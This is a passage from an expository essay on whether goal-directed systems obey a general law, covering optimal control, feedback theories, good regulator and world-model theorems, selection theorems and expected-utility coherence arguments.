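Take a trolley on a track, x metres from a mark where it should be. The controller chooses its velocity, so dx/dt = u. Being away from the mark is costly and so is moving fast, and the total cost is

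∫ (x² + r u²) dt

over all future time, where r is the price of effort relative to error. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the trolley is

0 = min over u of [ x² + r u² + (dV/dx) u ]

Guess that V = cx² for some constant c, so that dV/dx = 2cx. The bracket is then lowest at u = −cx/r. Putting that back in leaves x²(1 − c²/r) = 0, so c² = r. Taking the positive root gives

V = √r x²  and  u = −x/√r

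The negative root also satisfies the equation, but it makes the trolley move away from the mark. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns of this problem in tasks without a deadline, where one has to pick the solution that brings the system to its target. Here the negative root is easy to rule out, because a sum of squares can't be negative.

With r = 1/4, the best control is u = −2x, and the trolley obeys dx/dt = −2x. We can compare this with weaker and stronger corrections, starting 1 metre from the mark:

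| Control | Distance after 1 second (m) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| u = −x | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| u = −2x | 0.14 | 0.500 |
| u = −4x | 0.02 | 0.625 |

The weak correction spends too long away from the mark, and the strong one spends too much effort getting there.

The goal has led to an ordinary differential equation. If r is 100 and we measure time in minutes, the best control is u = −x/10, which is the law of the cooling tea, with x as the temperature gap between tea and room. As with the control theorist's equation for the slime mould, we can't tell from the formula alone whether there was a goal behind it.

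Unlike the ball, the trolley recovers from a knock, because the formula for u covers every position. But it recovers only from changes that the formula covers. Suppose someone reverses the wires on the motor, so that dx/dt = −u. The old formula now gives dx/dt = 2x, and the distance from the mark doubles about every third of a second. Levine's thermostat similarly chills the room once it controls an air conditioner. Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation again for the reversed motor gives u = 2x, which brings the trolley back. The trolley can therefore keep pursuing the goal after this kind of change on its own only if it carries whatever solves the equation.

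### Pontryagin's principle

The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues, also working in the 1950s, found a way to study one path at a time. They attach to the state a second list of numbers, the *costate* λ, and define H = ℓ(x, u) + λ·f(x, u). Along an optimal path,

dx/dt = ∂H/∂λ,  dλ/dt = −∂H/∂x,

and at each moment the control u makes H as small as possible.

Where the value function is smooth, λ is its slope at the current point on the path, so it measures how much a small change in the state would alter the future cost. For the trolley with r = 1/4, V is x²/2 and λ is x. Pontryagin's equations then give u = −2λ = −2x, as before.

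The two methods suit different problems. Pontryagin's equations are ordinary differential equations, even when the state has many variables. They are awkward to solve because x is fixed at the start and λ at the end. They usually produce a plan for a single starting point, and a plan that satisfies them may not be the best. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives the right action from every state, but requires V over the whole range of states.

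Pontryagin's equations also include Newton's law as a special case, in which the control is a particle's velocity and the quantity to minimise is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, summed over time. The mathematics of goals and the mathematics of motion are therefore closely related, even though they lack a shared theory.

A trained AI controller may not compute anything like the costate λ. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, studied neural networks that control a system while remembering past observations. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a memory could hold the costate. On a task where they could calculate the true costate, most networks trained only on reward contained no information about it beyond what a simple linear formula could extract from the system's state. Nearly all networks contained additional information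 about the costate once the researchers added a training signal for it.

### Rockets, savings and reaching hands

The same equation applies to very different subjects. In *Interplanetary Transfers via Deep Representations of the Optimal Policy* (2019), the state includes a spacecraft's mass, the control is its thrust, and the value function gives the minimum cost of a transfer between planets. In economics, the state can be an investor's wealth, and the controls are how much to spend and how much to put into risky assets. Economists maximise a benefit instead of minimising a cost, which only changes a sign.

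Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed in 2002 that people correct their movements as an optimal controller would. This implies the *minimal intervention principle*, that people should correct a disturbance only as far as it threatens the task. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* gives the example of steering a boat, where a gust needs a firmer correction in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

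*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* (2007) tested whether corrections depend on the goal in this way. Ten people reached with both hands at once. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, both hands moved a single cursor, shown at their average position, to a single target. The arm movements were similar in both conditions. On half the trials, a force pushed one hand, chosen at random, to the left or right.

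Suppose a push moves the single cursor 1 centimetre off course. One hand could bring it back by moving 2 centimetres, or both hands could move 1 centimetre each. If effort grows with the square of the correction, using one hand takes 4 units of effort and using both takes 2, so the theory predicts that the undisturbed hand will help. With two cursors, it predicts no such help, because the undisturbed hand can't correct the other hand's cursor.

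*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* reports that people's corrections changed with the task as the theory predicted. The experimenter had set the weights in the cost function from undisturbed movements, so people's responses to being pushed were a real test of the theory. The test was small, with ten participants and one kind of movement, but it does more than redescribe known behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

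The choice of cost function is much less certain. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes models in which people minimise the jerkiness of the hand's path or sudden changes in joint torque, and others based on noise that grows with the signal to the muscles. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) notes that most of the proposed costs agreed with experimental data, so it was unclear what the brain optimises.

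### What the modeller has to supply

This uncertainty reflects a general limitation of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which requires a cost, ℓ, but doesn't specify what it should be. In the experiment with two hands, the researcher knew the goal because he had set the task. Nobody sets a task for a slime mould, so we would need another way to determine its cost function.

Newton's laws don't specify the forces either, and Feynman says that physicists find the action for each new case by trial and error. But physics has a short list of forces that apply everywhere, such as gravity with its one constant, and there is no comparable list of cost functions. The trolley's r is like the stiffness of a spring, but choosing x² over some other function of x is more like choosing the spring's force law.

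The modeller also has to decide where the agent ends. When someone reaches for a cup, the control could be the signals to the muscles, which makes the arm part of the world that the agent steers, or the forces at the joints, which puts the muscles inside the agent. The equation works with either choice, but f and u will be different. An engineer can look for a robot arm's boundary in its wiring diagram, but finding the boundary of an ant colony or a company may be most of the problem.

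Even choosing the state variables takes care. Lee describes a robot whose model records its position but not its velocity. Two such robots could be in the same place but have different futures because their velocities differ, so V(x) would have no definite value and Bellman's principle would not apply.

### The cost of finding the best action

For most systems nobody can write down V as a formula. The direct method is to divide each state variable into steps and store V at every point of the resulting grid. Lee calculates that with 101 steps per variable, two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion. An arm with seven joints has at least fourteen variables, a position and a velocity for each joint, and its grid would have about 10²⁸ points. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

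Some problems avoid this difficulty. If f is linear and the cost is quadratic, as for the trolley, then V is also quadratic, and for fourteen variables 105 numbers describe it completely. For other problems, engineers plan near a single path, re-plan a short way ahead at every step, or train a neural network to approximate V. According to Lee, these methods give up some coverage, exactness or guarantees.

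The value function can also have corners. For example, if V is the shortest time needed to leave a corridor with an exit at each end, it rises steadily to the middle and then falls. It has no defined slope at the midpoint, where the best direction switches. Mathematicians handle such points with a weaker definition of a solution, so the theory is somewhat less elementary than it looks from its one-line equation.

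Planning gets harder still when the agent can't see the whole state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) analyses this problem. In a Markov decision process, each action moves the system from one state to another with known probabilities. If the agent always sees the current state, a computer can find the best *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent gets only partial clues, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even over a limited number of steps, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most likely no fast general method exists, and the paper shows that even unlimited computation in advance would probably not let the agent act optimally using only fast calculations as it goes.

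The difficulty comes from planning over beliefs. An agent lost in a building with 100 rooms needs a probability for each room, or 99 independent numbers, and the best action depends on all of them. Bellman's principle still holds, with the beliefs as the state, so the theory is as short as before. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no program answers every case correctly. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* attributes this result to Madani and colleagues (1999).

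These results concern the worst cases, and some partly hidden systems are easy. If the trolley's sensor is noisy, with errors that follow a bell curve, the best control is u = −2x with the best current estimate in place of x.

Mechanics also has equations that are short to state and hard to solve, but the difficulty matters more in optimal control. Three planets follow Newton's law whether or not anyone can solve the equations, whereas a chess player has to find the best move in order to play it. If finding the best action takes longer than the age of the universe, no physical system will behave as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation requires, and the equation no longer describes behaviour.

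A defender could compare optimal behaviour to motion without friction, an ideal that real systems approach. The comparison works for the trolley and, up to a point, for a reaching hand, but it works badly for chess. Every chess position has a definite value under perfect play, and two perfect players would differ only in which of the equally good moves they chose. Beginners and grandmasters both fall short of perfect play, and almost everything that distinguishes them is in how they fall short. To predict that, one has to know how the player searches for a move.

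## Do all successful goal-seekers share a mechanism?

Perhaps very few mechanisms can succeed at pursuing goals. If so, a theory of goal-directed systems could describe those mechanisms once and use measured constants to account for the differences between systems, as physics describes springs with one equation and a measured stiffness for each. If every chess player, organism and machine instead chose its actions in a different way, the theory would have to describe each one separately.

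### Purpose as feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that the mechanism is negative feedback. A system with negative feedback responds to the gap between its present state and its goal by acting to reduce it. Their essay helped start cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

*The Teleological Mechanism*, a forum post about the essay, explains how the essay classifies behaviour. Behaviour is active if the system supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as aimed at a goal, and purposeful behaviour is teleological if it depends on negative feedback. A cat chasing a mouse behaves teleologically because it corrects its path throughout the chase, whereas someone throwing a dart has a purpose but can't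 correct the dart's path after releasing it.

This idea removed the old puzzle about purpose of how a future outcome could cause present behaviour. In a feedback system, the present gap between the system's state and its goal causes the behaviour. The idea also fits the trolley, whose best control, u = −2x, is negative feedback.

But a system can have a goal without receiving feedback from it. Someone may spend an afternoon searching the house for keys they left in a café. No signal from the keys reaches the searcher, and the search never gets closer to them, yet it plainly has a purpose. A knight can even seek a grail that doesn't exist. A defender of the 1943 account can reply that the searcher compares what they see with an internal representation of the keys. That seems right, but then much of the explanation depends on the representation, which the theory of feedback does not describe.

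The account also counts a thermostat as purposeful, which is harmless if goal-directedness comes in degrees. A bigger problem is that the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, *The Teleological Mechanism* raises the question of whether a plant is passive, because its energy comes from the sun, or active, because it runs on energy it has stored.

### Perceptual control theory

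William Powers, who came to psychology from physics and engineering, turned feedback into a quantitative theory of behaviour. According to his perceptual control theory, people and animals act to keep their perceptions near certain reference values. The simplest case has one variable:

p = o + d

do/dt = k(r − p)

The perception p is the sum of the system's own output o and an outside disturbance d. The reference r is the value that the system keeps p near, and k sets how fast it corrects an error. Combining the two equations gives

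dp/dt = −k(p − r) + dd/dt

When the disturbance is steady, the last term vanishes, leaving an equation of the same form as those for the cooling tea and the slime mould. In Powers's theory, r can be called a goal because it belongs to the system, and the system's output changes to cancel outside effects on p. In the theory's larger models, the output of one loop sets the reference of the loop below it, so a person who wants to drink from a cup changes where they want their hand to be. This explains where most references come from, but not the ones at the top.

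Powers tested the theory with tracking tasks. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a mark, while a computer adds a slowly varying disturbance that the person can't see separately. If the computer instead adds a constant shift of 4 centimetres, and k is 5 per second, the model brings the cursor back to within about 0.3 centimetres of the mark in half a second. By then the handle has moved almost 4 centimetres the other way. When the disturbance varies slowly, the hand therefore traces a mirror image of it, while the cursor hardly moves. On a theory that treats behaviour as a response to what the person sees, the hand should follow the cursor instead.

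Experimenters fit k to each person and then compare the person's handle movements with the model's. Powers and his followers have reported correlations above 0.95, often close to 0.99, which are rare in psychology. These correlations are weaker evidence for the mechanism than they look. Suppose the disturbance alone would typically move the cursor by 4 centimetres, and two quite different controllers each keep it within about 0.4 centimetres of the mark. Both must move the handle to cancel nearly all of the disturbance, so their handle movements will correlate at about 0.99 even if their errors are unrelated. A high correlation therefore shows that the person controls the cursor, but to test the mechanism, experimenters have to check whether the model also predicts the small errors that remain.

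Critics also object that the tasks are narrow. The experimenter gives the person one goal and one continuous variable to control, and moving the handle always has the same effect. The equation does not cover cases where the person must first find out what the handle does. If someone reverses the handle, the equation fails, as the trolley's formula did with a reversed motor, and it does not explain how people notice the reversal and change the sign of k.

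### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby call correction by feedback a primitive and inferior method, because an error has to occur before the system can respond. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat if its blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its skin detects the cold and the cow responds before its blood cools.

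Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that the best regulators must contain a model of what they regulate. They thought this would be the basis for a "theoretical neurology", since the brain regulates an organism's survival and so would have to build models too.

The theorem needs only three variables. S is the state of the system to be regulated, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Take a room with a heating and cooling unit:

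| Weather (S) | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | chilly | freezing |
| Mild | warm | comfortable | chilly |
| Hot | stifling | warm | comfortable |

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero if one outcome is certain, and one bit for a fair coin flip.

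Suppose mild, hot and cold days are equally likely. The regulator keeps the room comfortable on mild and hot days, but on cold days it heats or stays off with equal probability. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Heating more often on cold days would shift probability from chilly to comfortable, which is already more likely, so the distribution would become less even and its entropy would fall. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy is zero.

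The same step works in general. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more likely overall. So when the entropy is as low as possible, the state of the system must determine the outcome. The regulator might still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby rule this out as unnecessary complexity. The regulator's action is then a fixed function of the system's state, and they call this function a model.

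This is a very weak sense of "model". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the function may give the same action in every state. It also repeats an example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty, which counts as excellent regulation because the outcome hardly varies. Together, these points imply that a heater jammed at full power would be an optimal regulator and a "model" of the weather if it brought the room to 177 °C in any weather.

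John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original Good Regulator paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. A regulator that copied that state as its output could therefore count as a model without working anything out.

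### When an agent has to store a model

Wentworth's repair changes the problem so that information arrives in two stages. The regulator first receives data X and keeps a summary M of it. Later it receives more data Y, which determines its task, and it has to act on M and Y alone.

Suppose someone reads several weather reports in the morning and may keep only a short note. In the evening a friend offers them a ticket that pays £1 if it rains the next day, at a price they can't know in advance. Buying is worthwhile on average if the chance of rain is higher than the price in pounds. At 35 pence, they should refuse if the reports imply a 30 per cent chance of rain and buy if the reports imply 40 per cent, so the note has to distinguish these cases. Since any price might come up, the note must distinguish every chance of rain from every other. But if two sets of reports imply the same chance,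 the best decision is the same at every price, so the note needn't record which set it was. The shortest adequate note therefore records only the chance of rain.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* proves this for systems in general. The summary M must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given X, under four conditions:

- The regulator acts optimally.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
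- The regulator stores as little as it can.
- For any two different sets of probabilities, some later task has different best actions.

M can now be called a model, because it contains the information about the system that can be learned from the data and leaves out the rest. The result also explains why a thermostat doesn't need a model. It faces the same task every minute and can act on the latest reading, so it doesn't need to store anything.

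However, the theorem applies only to systems that are both perfectly optimal and perfectly economical. Brains and trained networks are neither, and the theorem does not cover systems that come close. It also allows the regulator to store the required information in any form. One regulator could store the chance of rain as a number and another as the length of a stick. The theorem doesn't specify how the regulator computes the probabilities or uses them.

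### Beliefs in a thermostat

Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) addresses these cases and still proves that every good regulator has a model. The proof is possible because the paper counts a system as having a model if an observer can attribute one to it.

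A thermostat shows how the proof works. Suppose that in each time step the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then turns the heater off if the room has reached 21 °C, turns it on if the room has fallen to 19 °C, and otherwise leaves it alone. An observer decides that the goal is a temperature from 19 to 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues call the combinations of thermostat and room that meet the goal the *good set*.

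Starting from a good combination isn't always enough. If the room is at 21 °C and the heater is on, the next temperature is 22 °C. But four combinations lead only to one another:

| Heater | Room now | Room next | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | 20 °C | on |
| On | 20 °C | 21 °C | off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | off |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | on |

Virgo and colleagues call such a group a *regulating set*, because a system that starts inside it never leaves the good set. An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

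In the table, the heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20 °C, so the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. Likewise, "off" is the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 °C and then heated it would expect 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reported that the room had reached 21 °C, they would switch to a belief that includes 21 °C, as the thermostat does. If the sensor instead reported a temperature between the two limits, they could conclude that the room was at exactly 20 °C. The thermostat returns to "19 or 20", which is less precise but still true, and the definition allows this kind of forgetting.

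The theorem establishes that an agent keeps a system within the good set if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to the agent that update consistently and under which its goal is always met. If we wire the thermostat to an air conditioner, every starting point leads out of the good range, so no regulating set exists and we can no longer use the theorem to attribute a model of the room to the thermostat.

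This result needs few assumptions, but its proof is short because, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge, the beliefs are the regulating set restated in other terms. The result even applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one, unchanging belief. They call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a case change with every clue. One might measure the difference by how far a system's state is intertwined with its surroundings, but they leave that for later work.

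The observer also has to decide what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. Virgo and colleagues suggest that defining the goal as the set of states in which the system still exists might remove some of this freedom. As it stands, the theorem doesn't show that a doorstop, a thermostat and a detective share a mechanism, only that they can be described in the same form.

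### Reading the world off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* removes the observer's freedom by requiring much more success from the agent, which must be able to pursue many goals on request. The model must also match the real world within a stated error.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal consists of one or more sequences of sub-goals, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. Each sub-goal must be reached now, at the next step or eventually. For any goal whose sequences have at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

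The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two bets about the world. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with an unknown probability. We give the robot this goal: either press the red button, then try the door ten times and open it at most k times, or press the blue button, then try it ten times and open it more than k times. The robot has to commit itself with the first button. If the true probability is 0.7, its chances are:

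| k | Red: at most k openings | Blue: more than k openings | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

An optimal robot switches from blue to red at k = 7. To estimate the probability, we take the midpoint between the last blue value and the first red one, 6.5, and divide it by the number of tries, 10, which gives 0.65. With a hundred tries, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. We only need to see the robot's first action, not its attempts at the door. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole table of probabilities for the robot's world.

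Less competent robots give less precise answers. A robot that always achieves at least 80 per cent of the best possible chance still has to switch at 7. One that achieves only half of it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, and the estimate could then be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. In general, if P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This bound depends on depth and competence only through the product (n − 1)(1 − δ). An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 therefore has the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 101, which is about 0.065 for the door. So an agent that does even modestly well at very long tasks must carry accurate information about its world, even if it usually fails. The bound is less informative about rare events, because an error of 0.01 is small for the door but as large as the whole probability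 of something that happens once in a hundred tries.

The paper tests the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. On goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition, but the method still worked.

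However, these agents already had an explicit model, learned from experience and used to choose their actions. The experiment shows that one can recover such a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would develop one. The remaining error also seems to have come from the agents' own models. With 100 pairs of state and action, 10,000 steps give about a hundred observations of each, and estimating a probability from a hundred observations typically leaves an error of a few hundredths.

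### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not apply to agents with short horizons. If two slot machines pay out equally often, an agent that cares only about the next pull chooses optimally whichever it picks, so its choice can't tell us whether both pay out always or almost never. *General agents contain world models* uses a similar case to prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with the next step can't be used to narrow the range of any single probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. Thermostats are probably agents of this kind, and many of the cells and reflexes that a general theory should cover may be too.

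*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the buttons every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For the door, we can ask the robot to choose between opening it several times in a row and failing once. If the door opens with a probability of 0.7, three openings in a row (0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are not. These two choices by an optimal robot are enough to place the probability between 0.68 and 0.72.

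Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't fully see their surroundings, but finds this version strange because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, because the goals refer to the hidden states. It also has unlimited time, so wandering at random is an optimal way to carry out either bet, and it needs its knowledge only for the first choice, which bet to take. The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, because the agent could then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness might also break the result.

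Real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore replaces the single guarantee over all goals with a separate one for each transition between states. An agent may then have an accurate model of the parts of its world where it performs well and a poor one elsewhere.

A larger difficulty is the word "contain". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. The theorem uses "contain" in roughly this sense. It proves that the agent's policy determines the probabilities, but *General agents contain world models* says explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses them to plan. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without computing any predictions.

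The theorem also covers only new goals in an unchanged world. A related 2024 result, by two of the same researchers, shows that agents that can adapt to changes in the world itself must have learned what causes what. This takes more knowledge than handling new goals. An agent that only receives new goals could know that a falling barometer goes with rain without knowing whether the barometer causes the rain. It would need to know that if someone began tampering with barometers. The thermostat wired to an air conditioner faces this second kind of change, since it fails because its action has a new effect.

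These theorems support one short general law, that broad competence over long tasks requires accurate information about the world. They help much less in predicting what a particular agent will do, because the information is as complicated as the agent's world, and two agents with the same information could search for their moves in entirely different ways.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth wants results about the mechanism itself. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he traces his interest to the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists describe it as collecting information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions, but the mathematical models they write down are simple dynamical systems. He wants mathematics that would justify that description.

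His programme looks for *selection theorems*, results about which kinds of agent a broad class of environments will favour. *Understanding Selection Theorems* explains that selection also happens outside biology, as when markets bankrupt some traders or engineers scrap some designs. The theorems concern an agent's "type signature", Wentworth's term for what parts it has, what kind of data represents each part, and how the parts connect with one another and with the world.

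*Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of an engineer choosing between two mopping robots. One treats the current camera image as the state of the world, so if someone holds a photograph of another room up to the camera, it behaves as if it were in that room. The other remembers where it was, so it recognises that something is blocking its view and moves to see past it. If the engineer keeps whichever robots clean best, later designs will come to resemble the second. A selection theorem would prove exactly which environments favour this kind of memory.

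The programme includes the repaired regulator theorem and the coherence arguments that link consistent choices to utility functions. Wentworth hopes such results will eventually merge into a few fundamental theorems of agency, perhaps even one. That would be close to the compact theory Barbier asked for, although it would start from what survives selection rather than from roles.

Most results so far describe what the best agents do, not how they are built. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* says that the original theorem and its simpler variants may help to characterise agent-like behaviour but reveal nothing about structure. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth says internal structure is the problem that interests him most. He expects large evolved agents in complex environments to have separate parts for their world model, their goals and their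 search for actions, but he has no proof.

Wentworth also thinks theorems about perfect agents are the wrong approach, because neither evolution nor training reliably finds the best design. Evolution can reach a design only if similar designs also do fairly well, and the design will last only if it keeps working when the environment changes slightly. He calls such designs broad and robust optima. If the best action depends on information that arrives late, for example, a robust design will tend to wait for that information and then work out what to do. This is an informal argument for some kind of internal search.

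The evidence on modularity is better. Organisms consist of parts that interact much more within themselves than with each other, and simulated evolution has produced the same kind of structure when the goals varied in a modular way. Wentworth knew of no general theorem that explained this.

One of Wentworth's arguments for it seems to be backwards. Let x and y be small changes to two genes that together reduce fitness by x² + y² + 2cxy, where c measures how strongly the genes interact. He argues that the fitness peak is broadest when c is small, which would favour separate modules. But the area in which the loss of fitness stays below 1 is π/√(1 − c²), which is 3.1 when c is 0 and 5.2 when c is 0.8. The interaction makes the peak broader because a change in one gene can compensate for a change in the other. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, separately objects that modular body plans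 may have evolved because they let a small mutation make a large and usable change, such as an extra body segment, and not because they soften the effects of mutations.

A good selection theorem should also explain why some successful organisms lack a structure that others have. *Understanding Selection Theorems* asks why plants never evolved brains. One plausible answer is that a rooted plant can take so few actions that a detailed world model would use more energy than it saved. Nobody has yet proved how many choices an organism must face before a brain saves more energy than it uses.

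## Is maximising expected utility the general law?

A general law of goal-directed behaviour might not need to mention mechanisms at all. Decision theorists have long had a candidate that concerns only an agent's choices. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its *utility*, and picks the action with the highest utility on average. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(outcome of a in state s)

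The sum runs over the possible states of the world, and P(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s. If this were the general law, a chess player and an investor would differ only in P and U, much as two springs differ only in stiffness.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet four conditions. Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B if it likes A at least as much as B. Write pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the conditions roughly as follows:

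- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between them is worse than B.
- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of something else to both sides doesn't change the preference.

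Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to carrots. We can set the utility of an apple at 1 and of a carrot at 0, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. To find the utility of a banana, we look for the lottery between an apple and a carrot that this person likes exactly as much as a banana. If that lottery gives the apple with probability 0.7, the banana has a utility of 0.7.

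This one measurement predicts other choices. Suppose the same person can choose between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of an apple or a carrot, and the second gives an 80 per cent chance of a banana and otherwise a carrot. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.56, so they should take the second. Independence justifies this, because it lets us replace the banana with the equally good lottery. The second option then amounts to an apple with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and otherwise a carrot, which beats an apple with probability 0.5.

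The theory has content here because its prediction could fail. People violate the conditions in various ways, but many other animals come closer to satisfying them, according to research that Bales cites.

### A money pump

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should meet the conditions. The usual argument is that an agent that violates them will lose resources. In an example from Bales, an agent has preferences that run in a circle, which violates transitivity. It pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It then has an apple, as it did at the start, and 3 pence less.

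If it starts with £1, it can go round 33 times and still have an apple and a penny. It then spends the penny on a banana. In this *money pump*, each trade looks like an improvement at the time, but overall it has paid £1 to turn an apple into a banana.

Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, used such cases to argue that sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. They expected developers, competition and the systems' own efforts to make the systems more competent. Since competent agents don't lose resources for nothing, this process should remove preferences that a trader could exploit, and the agents that remain will satisfy the conditions of the theorem. If this *coherence argument* worked, its conclusion would be close to a general law, because it would apply to any capable agent, whatever it is made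 of.

### Is there a theorem behind the argument?

Critics object that no theorem shows that agents lose resources if they fail to maximise expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Some theorems about bets are, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy dominates it, but the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. So the argument needs a separate money pump for each condition on preferences, and each pump depends on assumptions about how the agent trades.

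Completeness is the most disputed condition. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Lyon against a job in Naples. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 a year would make them prefer Lyon, but it doesn't. Now suppose they hold the Lyon offer with the extra £100, swap it for Naples, and then swap Naples for Lyon without the £100. They have lost £100 a year although they never acted against a preference.

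But they didn't have to make the second swap. They could follow a rule of never accepting something worse than an option they have already turned down. If they know in advance which offers are coming, this rule protects them from the pump and never makes them choose against their preferences. They would still have no ranking of Lyon and Naples, and so no utility function.

Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to model behaviour, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. His view has some support, because the rule makes the person act as if they had formed a preference. After turning down Lyon with the bonus, they will always keep Naples rather than swap it for plain Lyon. But someone who was never offered Lyon with the bonus might make that swap, so this preference depends on past offers as well as on the jobs.

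Bales reports that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or any smaller amount. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. There is still a mathematical theory without continuity, in which the agent has several utility functions in order of priority and uses the later ones only to break ties. This theory allows more kinds of behaviour than expected utility theory, so it predicts less.

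Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every money pump. Company boards face strong competition, yet many of them vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
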